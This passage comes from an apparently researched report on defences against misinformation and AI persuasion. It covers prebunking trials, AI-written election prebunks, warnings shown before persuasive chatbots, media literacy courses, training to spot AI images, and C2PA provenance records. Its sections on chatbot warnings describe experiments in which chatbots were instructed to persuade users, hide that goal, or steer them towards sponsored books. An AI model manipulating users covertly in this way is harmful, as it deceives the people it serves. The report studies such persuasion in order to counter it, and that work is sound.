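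Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information, and neither made them more sceptical overall. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Huang, Jia and Yu, but it covers media literacy lessons in general.

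Stafford found the 33-experiment analysis rigorous and became more inclined to think that inoculation works, but was concerned that all the data came from the research group that promotes the method. If the experiments share a flaw, pooling more of them does not remove it. Stafford gives the example of test material with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, which people could learn to spot without getting better at judging ordinary news.

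That seems the most likely reason for the disagreement. Roozenbeek and colleagues wrote pairs of posts, one with the technique and one without it, so a person who learned the technique could sort them almost perfectly. Real news doesn't come in such pairs, since true stories use emotional language too. There is good evidence that a short video teaches people to recognise a technique, but much weaker evidence that this helps them decide what is true. The accuracy prompt is easy to add and seems worth including.

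A British trial that was due to finish in October 2026 may help answer this question. Its public registration, *Prebunking for Democracy* (2026), describes a comparison of in-person workshops, live webinars and videos, with a planned 6,625 participants. Participants judge whether posts are fact or fake, which is closer to the real task than naming a manipulation technique. However, each participant sees three fake posts and only one true one, so the trial will be much better at detecting a drop in belief in falsehoods than a rise in general scepticism.

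### Teaching the whole playbook

Most prebunking videos teach a technique that researchers picked in advance. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, instead worked out which techniques appear in false claims, using 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked in 51 languages between 2019 and 2024. A language model labelled the persuasion tactics in each claim, and two researchers reduced the resulting 28,000 labels to 48 strategies in 13 groups.

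Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Distorting information was far more common than inventing it. Fear, conspiracy theories and fabrication tended to appear together, often with appeals to group identity. The link between conspiracy theories and fear held in all 15 languages with enough claims to test.

The researchers turned these findings into a written briefing, with three practice claims and feedback, and tested it on 749 American adults. One group received the full briefing, which ended with a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. Other groups received only the techniques, only the reminder, an accuracy prompt, or nothing. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. Seven were true, and GPT-4o had written the other 13.

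On average, the gap between participants' ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with no briefing, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size. The gain was 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80) on claims about topics participants called unfamiliar and 0.04 points on familiar topics. The difference between unfamiliar and familiar topics was significant in a test that Guo and colleagues had registered in advance.

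Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, so this training did not produce general scepticism. The reminder may have helped, though teaching the techniques without it did not detectably lower belief in true claims. A parallel test on language models gives some evidence that the reminder can help. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims as less believable when it received the techniques alone, and adding the reminder reversed the drop.

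The gain on unfamiliar claims makes sense, because people who know the facts have less need for clues in the wording. But participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, and the briefing could have influenced their answers. Only 85% of those given the techniques finished, compared with 92% of the others, so the people who stayed may have been more motivated. The accuracy prompt produced no detectable gain here, which weakens the case for relying on it.

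Unusually, this trial used false claims written by AI, but participants read short statements and did not talk to a persuasive chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots persuade best by supplying facts and evidence, so a person trained to notice fear or scapegoating might see nothing wrong with a long list of selected facts.

### How quickly the training fades

Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises the best evidence on how prebunking's effects fade, which comes from five experiments with 11,759 Americans. The researchers tested people immediately, after about 10 days and after about 30 days. The *Bad News* game had no significant effect after nine days. A written lesson about the scientific consensus on climate change seemed to help a little at 30 days, but the result was inconclusive. In the last experiment, a video on emotional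 language had a meaningful effect for 30 days, and a 30-second version worked as well as one lasting nearly two minutes. For all three formats, most of the loss of effect came in the first few days.

People who remembered more of the lesson resisted manipulation better later. Motivation to resist also mattered, but less. The results of boosters given at about 10 days fit this pattern. A booster that reminded viewers how to spot emotional manipulation preserved the video's full effect at 30 days, while repeating the original video or only renewing the warning preserved about 86%. Boosters for the game and the written lesson produced no statistically significant benefit over a single session. Up to 60% of participants dropped out of one experiment, so some of these comparisons are weak.

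Estimates of how long the emotional-language video's effect lasts differ widely. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite earlier research in which it decayed within 48 hours. The Instagram study found no decay after five months, when 66.4% of the treated group answered correctly, compared with 44.0% of the control group. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because a lesson on a single technique is easier to remember. Another explanation is that the people who watched the video were better at the quiz from the start, and a gap the video didn't cause would not fade. The number of answers also fell to 244 in the treated group but did not fall in the control group, and the researchers could not check whether the same people had answered both times.

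### Prebunks written by AI

Prebunking a particular rumour used to require an expert to study it and write a reply, which takes too long in the last days of an election campaign. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, used a language model for most of the writing. They gave it an article promoting an election rumour and official answers to common questions about election security, and revised their instructions until its reply needed no editing. They then used the same instructions for all five rumours in the trial, which concerned voter fraud, voter rolls, hacking, voting machines and "blue shift", the movement towards Democratic candidates as late-counted votes come in.

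Before the 2024 presidential election, 4,293 registered American voters took part in an experiment. Half read an AI-written prebunk of an election rumour, and half read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. The researchers had adapted this article from the right-wing news site Breitbart, according to Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who hadn't read the prebunk and went from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. The prebunk therefore did little to reduce existing belief, but it largely kept the article from increasing it.

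The benefit was about half a point, and part of it lasted a week. It was similar for Republicans and Democrats. The prebunks also raised belief in accurate statements about elections, so they did not work by making people doubt everything. Prebunking a single claim has an advantage over training people in techniques because it gives them facts to believe as well as something to reject. After the misleading article, both groups became less confident that officials would count votes accurately across the country, but the drop was smaller among people who had read the prebunk. That difference was no longer significant a week later.

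Articles that came straight from the model worked as well as those that people had also reviewed. Experts still spent time refining the instructions, chose which official facts to supply, and picked five rumours that were already well known. The test does not show how the system would handle a new rumour that officials have not yet answered.

The trial paid people to take part and showed them the prebunk directly before the rumour, which is about the most favourable timing possible. In Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, Linegar describes plans for shorter formats, such as posts and videos, and for chatbots based on each state's election rules. Shorter formats may be necessary, because seven out of eight people on Instagram did not watch even half of the 19-second lesson.

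## Do warnings about chatbots reduce their influence?

A warning in a chat window appears where people are already reading, so it avoids the difficulty of reaching people that limits prebunking videos. But it doesn't teach people to recognize manipulation techniques, and they have to work out for themselves how to respond to the chatbot.

### Why knowing the intent helps

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how consumers learn what sellers want and which tactics they use, and how they use this knowledge to cope with a sales pitch. A shopper who learns that a friendly adviser earns commission will judge the adviser's praise of a product differently. Chatbots give people few such cues, because a chatbot instructed to sell or campaign can sound just like one instructed to help.

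Psychologists had been testing warnings about persuasion for decades before chatbots. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined 17 studies in which people heard or read a message that opposed their views. People who were warned beforehand moved 0.38 standard deviations less towards the message than people who were not. Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade worked about as well as warnings that also gave the message's topic and position.

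In six experiments, warnings cut persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on topics that affected participants directly, such as new exams at their own university, but by only 0.01 on topics that did not. Warnings had no detectable effect in three studies where people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that warned people resist by thinking up arguments for their own side, which takes motivation and attention.

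Even then, the warnings gave only partial protection, since across seven studies people who got both the warning and the message ended up somewhat closer to the message's position than people who got neither. Most of this research used small samples and messages from human speakers or writers, who could not adapt to each reply as a chatbot does.

### A short warning before the chat

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning on 3,208 Americans in two preregistered experiments. The warning told participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, sometimes make honest mistakes, and can have other motives. It added that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may select information to favour one side.

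In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome combined four opinion questions with a choice of whether $100 should go to an organisation opposed to gentrification or one in favour of zoning reform. The warning reduced the shift towards the model's position by 1.81 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

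In the second, 1,216 people talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions, on subjects such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. The same warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, though the interval just included zero. A third group was also told which side the model had instructions to argue for, and its shift was 3.50 points smaller than that of people with no warning. Adding this detail to the warning made no detectable difference.

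Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or 2.06 points. People without a warning moved by about 8.4 points on average, so 2.06 points is only a quarter of that change. The percentages differ because the chatbots moved people much further on some topics than on others, and the 48.1% and 2.06-point averages weight the topics differently. The reduction was about half in relative terms but small in points.

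The 8.4 points also include some change that the chatbot did not cause. The chatbot usually argued against a person's starting position, so anyone who gave an extreme answer the first time and a milder one the second time counted as persuaded. This drift affects people with and without a warning alike, so the comparison between them is fair. But a warning can't prevent drift, so it may have removed more than 48% of the persuasion that the chatbot did cause.

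Orchinik and Rand also asked people how much they trusted generative AI in general. Trust fell by 0.83 points more among those who saw a warning, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. That is reassuring, but the experiments did not test discernment, because every chatbot argued for one side. We don't know whether the warning would also have made people dismiss sound advice from a balanced chatbot.

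The warning came just before the conversation, which is the best timing if distraction cancels the effect of warnings. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so the benefit could shrink or disappear within weeks. People who have just read that an AI may manipulate them may also be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds. The topics were political opinions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when a chatbot tries to change factual beliefs, for example by promoting a conspiracy theory.

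### Telling people what the chatbot is for

In a British experiment, a different warning also cut persuasion by about half. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults talk to a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policies, chosen because chatbots had strongly shifted opinion on them before. Some people first saw a card saying that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including one to hide its goal. A banner repeated the warning throughout the chat.

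These people moved by 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 for people who saw no card. A card that said only that the chatbot was an AI made no difference.

People who saw the full card were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing against the chatbot more. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they weren't ending the chat early. They were not significantly angrier. These results fit Wood and Quinn's explanation that warned people resist by thinking of counterarguments. The participants' answers can't prove it, though, because they gave them after their final opinions.

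Still, half of the effect remained even when a card explained the whole scheme. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, the AI also shifted voters who knew that it would try to persuade them.

Warnings seem to reduce chatbots' influence less when people are shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then asked American readers to choose a book. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one. With an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels beside the books, 55.5% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. On an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one.

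The chatbot's promotion therefore added about 39 percentage points, and the warning and labels reduced that by less than 6. Given the margins of error, the reduction could be as large as about 12 points, which would still be less than a third of the effect. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers recruited the two groups about three weeks apart.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to how the chatbot argued. Much of its influence seemed to come from describing the other books flatly or with many caveats, which a label on the sponsored book does not reveal. The low stakes may matter too, since few people have a view to defend when they pick a novel, and Wood and Quinn found that warnings had no effect on topics people had little stake in.

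### Does learning how AI works help?

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, a tutorial of about 15 minutes called LLMimic. Participants play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and then choose the answers that people would prefer, and they see how a model can learn to flatter, stereotype or persuade.

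About half of the trial's 274 participants took the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones. Those who took the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = .045).

A 42% cut in the odds of giving in means a smaller percentage cut in the number of people who give in. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The confidence interval runs from a 1% cut in the odds to a 66% cut, so in this example the true figure for the tutorial group could be anywhere from about 25% to almost 50%.

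The trial suggests that the tutorial helps, but it can't reliably show by how much. Small studies reach statistical significance only when the measured effect is large, so those that only just reach it tend to overstate the benefit. Each version of the test had only about 45 people per group, too few for firm conclusions about charity, fraud or hotels separately. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands, and nobody tested them again later.

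The tutorial seemed to reduce persuasion in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, including legitimate persuasion. They also could not explain how it worked. People rated their own knowledge of AI more highly after the tutorial, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade.

### When the AI's text is an article

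People also read AI-written text outside chat windows, often without knowing who produced it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, gave 1,223 Americans in two experiments either a neutral article or a misleading one. The misleading article, written by ChatGPT, argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. It swayed readers about equally whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human.

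| What readers saw with the article | Trust in AI-generated information | The article's influence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's usual disclaimer, afterwards: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| A passage beforehand on why AI text can be biased or invented | Lower | No significant reduction |
| A correction afterwards, saying that the arguments were misleading and giving criticisms of the theory | No detectable change | Reduced by 0.36 standard deviations |
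| Both the passage and the correction | Lower | Not detectably different from zero |

The second row shows why surveys of trust are a poor way to judge whether readers are protected. Readers trusted AI less in general but still accepted much of what this article said. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers knew too little economics to see what was wrong with it, and only the correction gave them reasons to reject it.

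The results do not prove that corrections work better than warnings, because the difference between the passage and the correction in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. The passage reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

The contrast with the chatbot trials may come from the content of the warnings. Most of the passage was about why AI gets things wrong, and readers may have assumed they would spot an error. Orchinik and Rand warned people that the AI might be trying to influence them, which gives people more reason to argue back. The topic probably mattered too, because Spearing and colleagues chose one that people tend not to have firm opinions about.

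*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, a follow-up with 400 participants, got better results from a similar lesson. It used an AI-written article about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Explaining how AI text can mislead reduced the article's effect on beliefs, and adding an educational activity reduced it further, but neither version eliminated it.

### Who would show the warning?

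In these trials, the researchers controlled both the chatbot and the warning. Outside the laboratory, the chatbot's operator decides whether to show a warning, and an operator who wants to persuade people in secret will not add one that halves the chatbot's influence.

Honest campaigns also have reasons to leave it out. In the British trial, people who saw the full card judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

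Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect for chatbots on August 2, 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. It does not require them to disclose what the AI is trying to do, which was the part of the warning that worked. EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they used personal data for targeting, but they don't cover chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest these rules as a model. They add that operators could lie about their purpose, so disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

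Users rarely notice careful persuasion, so auditors would need to see a chatbot's instructions to detect it. When Salvi and colleagues told their models to hide their intent, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported any bias. They propose independent audits of these instructions and rules that separate giving advice from selling.

Neither measure would stop a propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a private server and ignores the law. Someone else would have to give the warning, such as a browser maker, a phone company or an election office. They could give a general warning without knowing the chatbot's hidden instructions, and Orchinik and Rand found that their general warning did about as well as the specific one. An outsider could also provide a second AI that privately advises users during a conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, a small study by Wachowiak,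 Blain and colleagues (2026), such an AI more than halved manipulation but also put users off some good advice.

A general warning has to appear close to the conversation, and probably before every conversation, including those with honest chatbots. People may stop reading it, as they do with cookie notices, and none of these trials tested repeated warnings. The warning could also reduce the influence of helpful chatbots, such as those that talk people out of conspiracy beliefs.

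A warning halves the chance of persuading someone, so even if it kept working, it would only double the cost per person persuaded. That could matter to a campaign that pays $74 per person, but for a chatbot that people seek out themselves, the cost would rise from about $1 to $2.

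## What do media literacy lessons change, and for how long?

Schools, libraries and charities teach media literacy so that people can check sources anywhere, including where nobody has added a warning. The lessons last from a minute to several years.

### What the lessons teach

The shortest lessons are lists of tips, such as the one Facebook showed to users in 14 countries. Its advice includes being sceptical, noticing how a post makes you feel, and checking whether the images are authentic. Librarians have often taught the CRAAP test, a checklist covering currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Readers can answer most of its questions without leaving the page, so their answers depend largely on what the page's owner chose to put there.

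Many teachers now prefer lateral reading, which Stanford University researchers took from professional fact-checkers. Fact-checkers spend little time studying an unfamiliar site and open new browser tabs to see what others say about it. *Moving Beyond Willpower* (Goodsett, 2026) describes a related method, Mike Caulfield's SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its origin. Full school courses combine such methods with discussion and homework over several months.

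### Checking an article that AI wrote

Suppose a group calling itself the Household Power Institute publishes an AI-written article titled "Data centers have raised your power bill by 20%". The article is clear, has no spelling mistakes and quotes a named researcher. The site has a staff page with portraits.

A lateral reader opens a new tab before getting drawn into the argument and searches for the institute's name, ignoring results from its own site. The search finds no news coverage, no funders and no mention older than two months. The reader then searches for the subject in different words, because the exact headline would mostly bring up copies of the same article. A regional newspaper reports that prices rose at the grid operator's latest capacity auction and links to the announcement, which gives 20% as the rise in the price of capacity. If capacity makes up a tenth of a household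 bill, the bill went up by about 2%.

The reader now knows that data centers may be pushing up bills, though by far less than the article claims, and didn't have to work out whether AI wrote the article. Lateral reading means checking who is behind a claim and whether anyone independent confirms it, and neither changes when the claim is better written.

Advice about surface errors has aged much worse. Language models don't make the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to expose foreign propagandists and fraudsters, and an "About" page with staff biographies costs nothing to produce. For images, the standard advice was to look for malformed hands and garbled signs. A six-fingered hand is still a sign of a fake, but its absence no longer suggests that a photograph is real. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025), in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*,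 taught people to look for both malformed hands and garbled signs, but warned that some image generators could already produce readable text and that such tips may soon be obsolete.

Lateral reading can also backfire. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments and found that looking up a false story can make people believe it more. Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, cite research suggesting this is likely because people who know little about current events end up with "evidence" from poor sources. A propagandist with cheap AI can supply that evidence. If the Household Power Institute had also set up three sham news sites, the reader's search might have turned up apparent confirmation.

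Another problem is that chatbots can make claims faster than people can check them. In the 2026 persuasion contest, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than an hour, several times as long as the conversation.

### What the trials found

Trials of media literacy lessons differ most in length. Guess, Lerner and colleagues had people read tips modelled on Facebook's (*A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, 2020). Badrinathan trained people in person for an hour during India's 2019 elections (*Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, 2021). Nygren and colleagues gave Swedish pupils a single lesson, in which they played the *Bad News* game or practised fact-checking in a workshop. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested the Stanford lessons in an American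 school district (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2021). Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues ran the longest course, working with a state government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state (*Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025).

| Trial | Participants | Lesson | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | National sample of Americans; highly educated Indians online | Tips, read once | Discernment up 26.5% in the US and 17.5% in India; still measurable weeks later in the US only |
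| Badrinathan | 1,224 people in India | One hour in person | No effect |
| Nygren and colleagues | 459 pupils at one Swedish school | One lesson | No detectable effect after three months |
| Wineburg and colleagues | 499 American high school pupils | Six one-hour classes over three months | Larger gains than ordinary classes in judging credibility |
| Amar and colleagues | 13,592 pupils in 583 Indian villages | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks | Discernment up 0.32 standard deviations within weeks and 0.26 after four months |

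The percentages in the first row are relative to the starting gap, so in the United States a gap of 30 points would grow to about 38. The gains were small in standard deviations, about 0.20 in the United States and 0.11 in India. The same tips had no effect when interviewers delivered them face to face in a largely rural part of northern India, where few people used social media.

The Bihar course is the best evidence that the effects of lessons can last. Teachers met pupils aged 13 to 18 in community libraries after school and taught them what misinformation is, how bias affects readers and news outlets, how to judge a source, and how to talk to relatives who spread falsehoods. In one exercise, a pupil played a child whose parent repeats a false claim at the dinner table. Pupils in the comparison villages took four classes in conversational English, so both groups had a similar experience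 apart from the content.

Afterwards, pupils judged eight health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Those who had taken the course were less likely to believe that cow urine cures COVID-19 or that exorcism treats snake bites. Four months later, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils and also asked about political stories that had gone viral during India's 2024 election. Pupils who had taken the course were 0.31 standard deviations better at telling true political stories from false ones, even though the course had avoided politics. Their parents also did better on health claims, by 0.27 standard deviations, perhaps because pupils brought home handouts and assignments.

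Part of the gain could reflect better teaching, because the organisers picked 50 teachers from 400 applicants and trained them, while the English teachers came from a separate pool. It may also have helped that every pupil had volunteered for a government certificate course. Only 11.5% of pupils owned a phone, so the results are weak evidence of how teenagers behave online. The media literacy lessons produced no overall change in the two measures closest to behaviour, choosing a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine and volunteering to correct rumours, although boys became more willing to act.

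Pooled results look stronger than those from any of these trials. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found an average benefit of 0.60 standard deviations. The interventions reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations, improved discernment by 0.76 and reduced sharing by 1.04. Several sessions worked better than one.

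Those averages are probably too high. The consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes that studies of literacy lessons that find no effect may go unpublished. The figure for sharing needs particular caution, because only two of the 80 experiments reviewed in *Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) measured actual behaviour. The review covered experiments published up to the end of 2022, including many on prebunking, and four in five measured outcomes only immediately after the lesson.

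In their review, lessons made people better at judging misinformation in 40 of 51 comparisons, but changed beliefs about the topic in only 10 of 24 and attitudes in 4 of 13. These counts don't reflect how large each effect was, but they suggest that people can learn to recognise a false message without becoming much harder to persuade.

### Why some lessons change nothing

The most obvious explanation is that many lessons are too short. Badrinathan helped run both the one-hour training that failed and the 14-week course that worked, although the two also differed in audience and content. In Bihar, benefits appeared only among pupils who attended at least two classes, but this comparison is unreliable because keener pupils probably attended more often. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the next step is a trial in Brazilian public schools that compares two ways of teaching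 the subject.

Another possibility is that lessons teach a skill most people already have. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* pooled judgements from 194,438 people in 40 countries. When asked, they rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. On this view, people share falsehoods because they don't stop to ask whether a story is true, and another lesson in spotting fakes would not prompt them to ask.

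The Swedish trial fits this explanation. Pupils could use Google or reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture has appeared, while they judged the posts. Only 12% of the fact-checking group did so before the workshop, and 13% did three months after it. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) tested a short guide to reverse image search together with incentives, and found that incentives improved both discernment and checking. Goodsett argues instead that, because fact-checking takes willpower every time, teachers should help students rearrange their feeds and subscriptions so that they meet better information.

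Some trials are also too small to find a realistic effect. Nygren and colleagues planned for 1,000 pupils, enough to detect a gain of about 0.33 standard deviations, but ended up with 459, of whom 79 were in the control group. Their trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in Bihar.

### Do lessons only make people more sceptical?

Short, general tips often make people more sceptical of accurate information as well as false information. Guess and colleagues found that their tips lowered belief in both mainstream and false headlines, though belief in false ones fell further. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. In the review by Droog and colleagues, lessons made people worse at judging accurate information in ten comparisons, better in two, and no different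 in seven.

Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu asked 1,012 Americans to rate their belief in 40 headlines from 0 to 10. Twenty were real headlines with real photographs, and 20 were false headlines with AI-generated images. Before rating them, one group read general tips adapted from Facebook's, and another read tips on spotting AI images.

| Lesson | Belief in false headlines | Belief in real headlines | Gap |
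|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.55 |
| General tips | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.58 |
| Tips on AI images | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.78 |

The general tips cut belief in both real and fake headlines by about half a point, almost entirely by making people more sceptical of headlines in general. The tips on AI images widened the gap between belief in real and fake headlines, but they cut belief in real ones as much as the general tips did. The modest improvement in telling them apart may shrink, because it relied on visible flaws that only half of the fake images had.

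Longer lessons have better results. In Bihar, pupils at first became slightly more sceptical of true claims, and four months later this effect was too small to distinguish from zero. However, the true health claims in the first survey included that smoking causes lung cancer and that handwashing prevents infections, which nearly everyone already believed, so they were a weak test of how pupils would treat a surprising true story.

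*Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* describes a lesson in Hungary that cast participants as their family's expert on misinformation. Four weeks later, they believed false political news less than a control group did and believed real news just as much. The gain in telling real news from false was 0.21 standard deviations, but a second statistical test in the paper favoured no gain over a gain by about four to one.

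### Do lessons make people overconfident?

The evidence that lessons cause overconfidence is weaker. Swedish pupils who said they could easily find information online were no better at judging news. *What you see is not what you get anymore* suggests that even people with more expertise may be too sure of their ability to spot AI images. Neither finding shows that lessons are the cause.

Droog and colleagues found that six of the seven lessons tested for an effect on confidence made people more confident in their judgements. Some of the added confidence was probably justified, because most lessons improved people's judgement of false news. Confidence in judging true news would be harder to justify. Researchers could test whether confidence rises faster than accuracy by asking people how sure they are of each answer before and after a lesson.

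### Training people to spot AI images

Most of the recent trials on AI-generated material have dealt with images, as have some of the newest classroom resources. Minichiello (2026), in the teachers' newsletter *The Sift*, presents a video series called *Two Truths and AI*, in which viewers see three short clips and guess which one AI made.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from fake ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images. Pointing out flaws in example images worked best.

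Trained professionals can improve too. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 United States government analysts. Each judged whether 40 images were real, took a 30-minute class and then judged 40 more. Accuracy rose from 72% by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real images, which analysts recognised more often after the class. Earlier training on portraits had usually done the reverse. In one study, it raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5.

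The analysts had unlimited time and took the second test straight after the class, which taught the flaws of generators available in 2024. Newer generators make fewer of those mistakes, so the training would need constant updating. Kamali and colleagues also describe a case in which inspecting the site was more reliable than studying the picture. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, a social media account posted an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains until it had completed safety inspections, which delayed 32 services.

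### Finland, Estonia and international rankings

Finland has long included media literacy in its school curriculum, and Estonian upper secondary pupils take a compulsory course on media and influence. Supporters of such teaching often cite the Media Literacy Index, a ranking of European countries by the Open Society Institute in Sofia. Finland regularly comes first, and Estonia is usually near the top.

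The index is better understood as an estimate of how well a society's general conditions might help it resist misinformation than as a test of whether people can tell true claims from false ones. It combines scores for press freedom, school results in reading, science and mathematics, the share of people with a university education, trust in other people, and online participation in public affairs. Finland would probably rank near the top even if its schools had never taught media literacy.

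Even a perfect test of the skill would not show that the lessons produced it. Finland and Estonia differ from lower-ranked countries in many ways that could affect the skill, including the quality of their schools and news media. Countries with strong schools may also be quicker to add such lessons. Amar and colleagues, who mention both countries, found no rigorous evaluation of sustained classroom programmes before their own.

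Governments and international bodies could collect better evidence as they expand media literacy programmes. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, ran 26 programmes in 59 countries and regions between 2022 and 2023, according to Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024). If a ministry can't start everywhere at once, it can choose the first schools by lottery and compare their pupils with those at schools still waiting.

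The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) plans to add media and AI literacy to the 2029 round of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. Pupils will work in a simulated online environment that includes websites, social media and AI tools. This would measure directly what pupils can do, whereas the index uses indirect indicators. But it would test them at only one point in time, so a high score could come from good lessons, good schools in general or habits learned at home. It would also miss adults, and the Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that finding a way to teach them remains a challenge.

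## What does a provenance record prove, and does it reach the reader?

A provenance record documents a file's history, so it stays useful as image generators improve, unlike lessons on spotting fake images. The main open standard for such records is Content Credentials, published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). This industry group draws on two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

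### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a newspaper photographer had gone to the railway bridge in Lancaster on the night someone posted the fake image showing it damaged, and had photographed it intact with a camera that supports Content Credentials.

The camera first writes a set of statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. They might give the time, the camera model and the source of the image, here a camera rather than an AI model. They need not name the photographer, because C2PA leaves personal identity to optional extensions, partly to protect privacy.

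The camera then ties these statements to the picture with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's data. Changing one pixel produces a different string, and finding a second picture with the same string is practically impossible. The camera stores the picture's hash among the statements, calculates a hash of each statement, and lists those hashes in a summary called the claim.

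The camera then signs the claim with a private key, a number it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key made the signature and that nobody has altered the claim since. Because the claim contains the hashes of everything else, one signature protects both the statements and the picture.

A signature is of little use unless the reader knows whose key made it. A certificate links the public key to a named signer, as on secure websites. C2PA requires a product to pass a conformance and security evaluation before it can get a certificate, so the signer is usually a camera or a program rather than a person. C2PA also keeps a trust list of the authorities that may issue certificates. Checking software must trace a certificate back to that list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

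When the photographer later crops the picture, an editing program that supports the standard writes a new record that lists the crop and includes the camera's record, then signs it with its own certificate. A reader can now follow the history back to the camera. But the published file doesn't contain the uncropped original, so the reader's software can't check it and has to rely on the editing program, which checked the original when the photographer opened it and recorded the result.

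When the newspaper publishes the picture, the reader's software recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the signer's authority on the trust list. The check can end in several ways:

| Result | What the reader learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Record matches the file, signer on the trust list | Which product signed, what it stated, and that the file has not changed since | Whether the statements are accurate and the scene is real |
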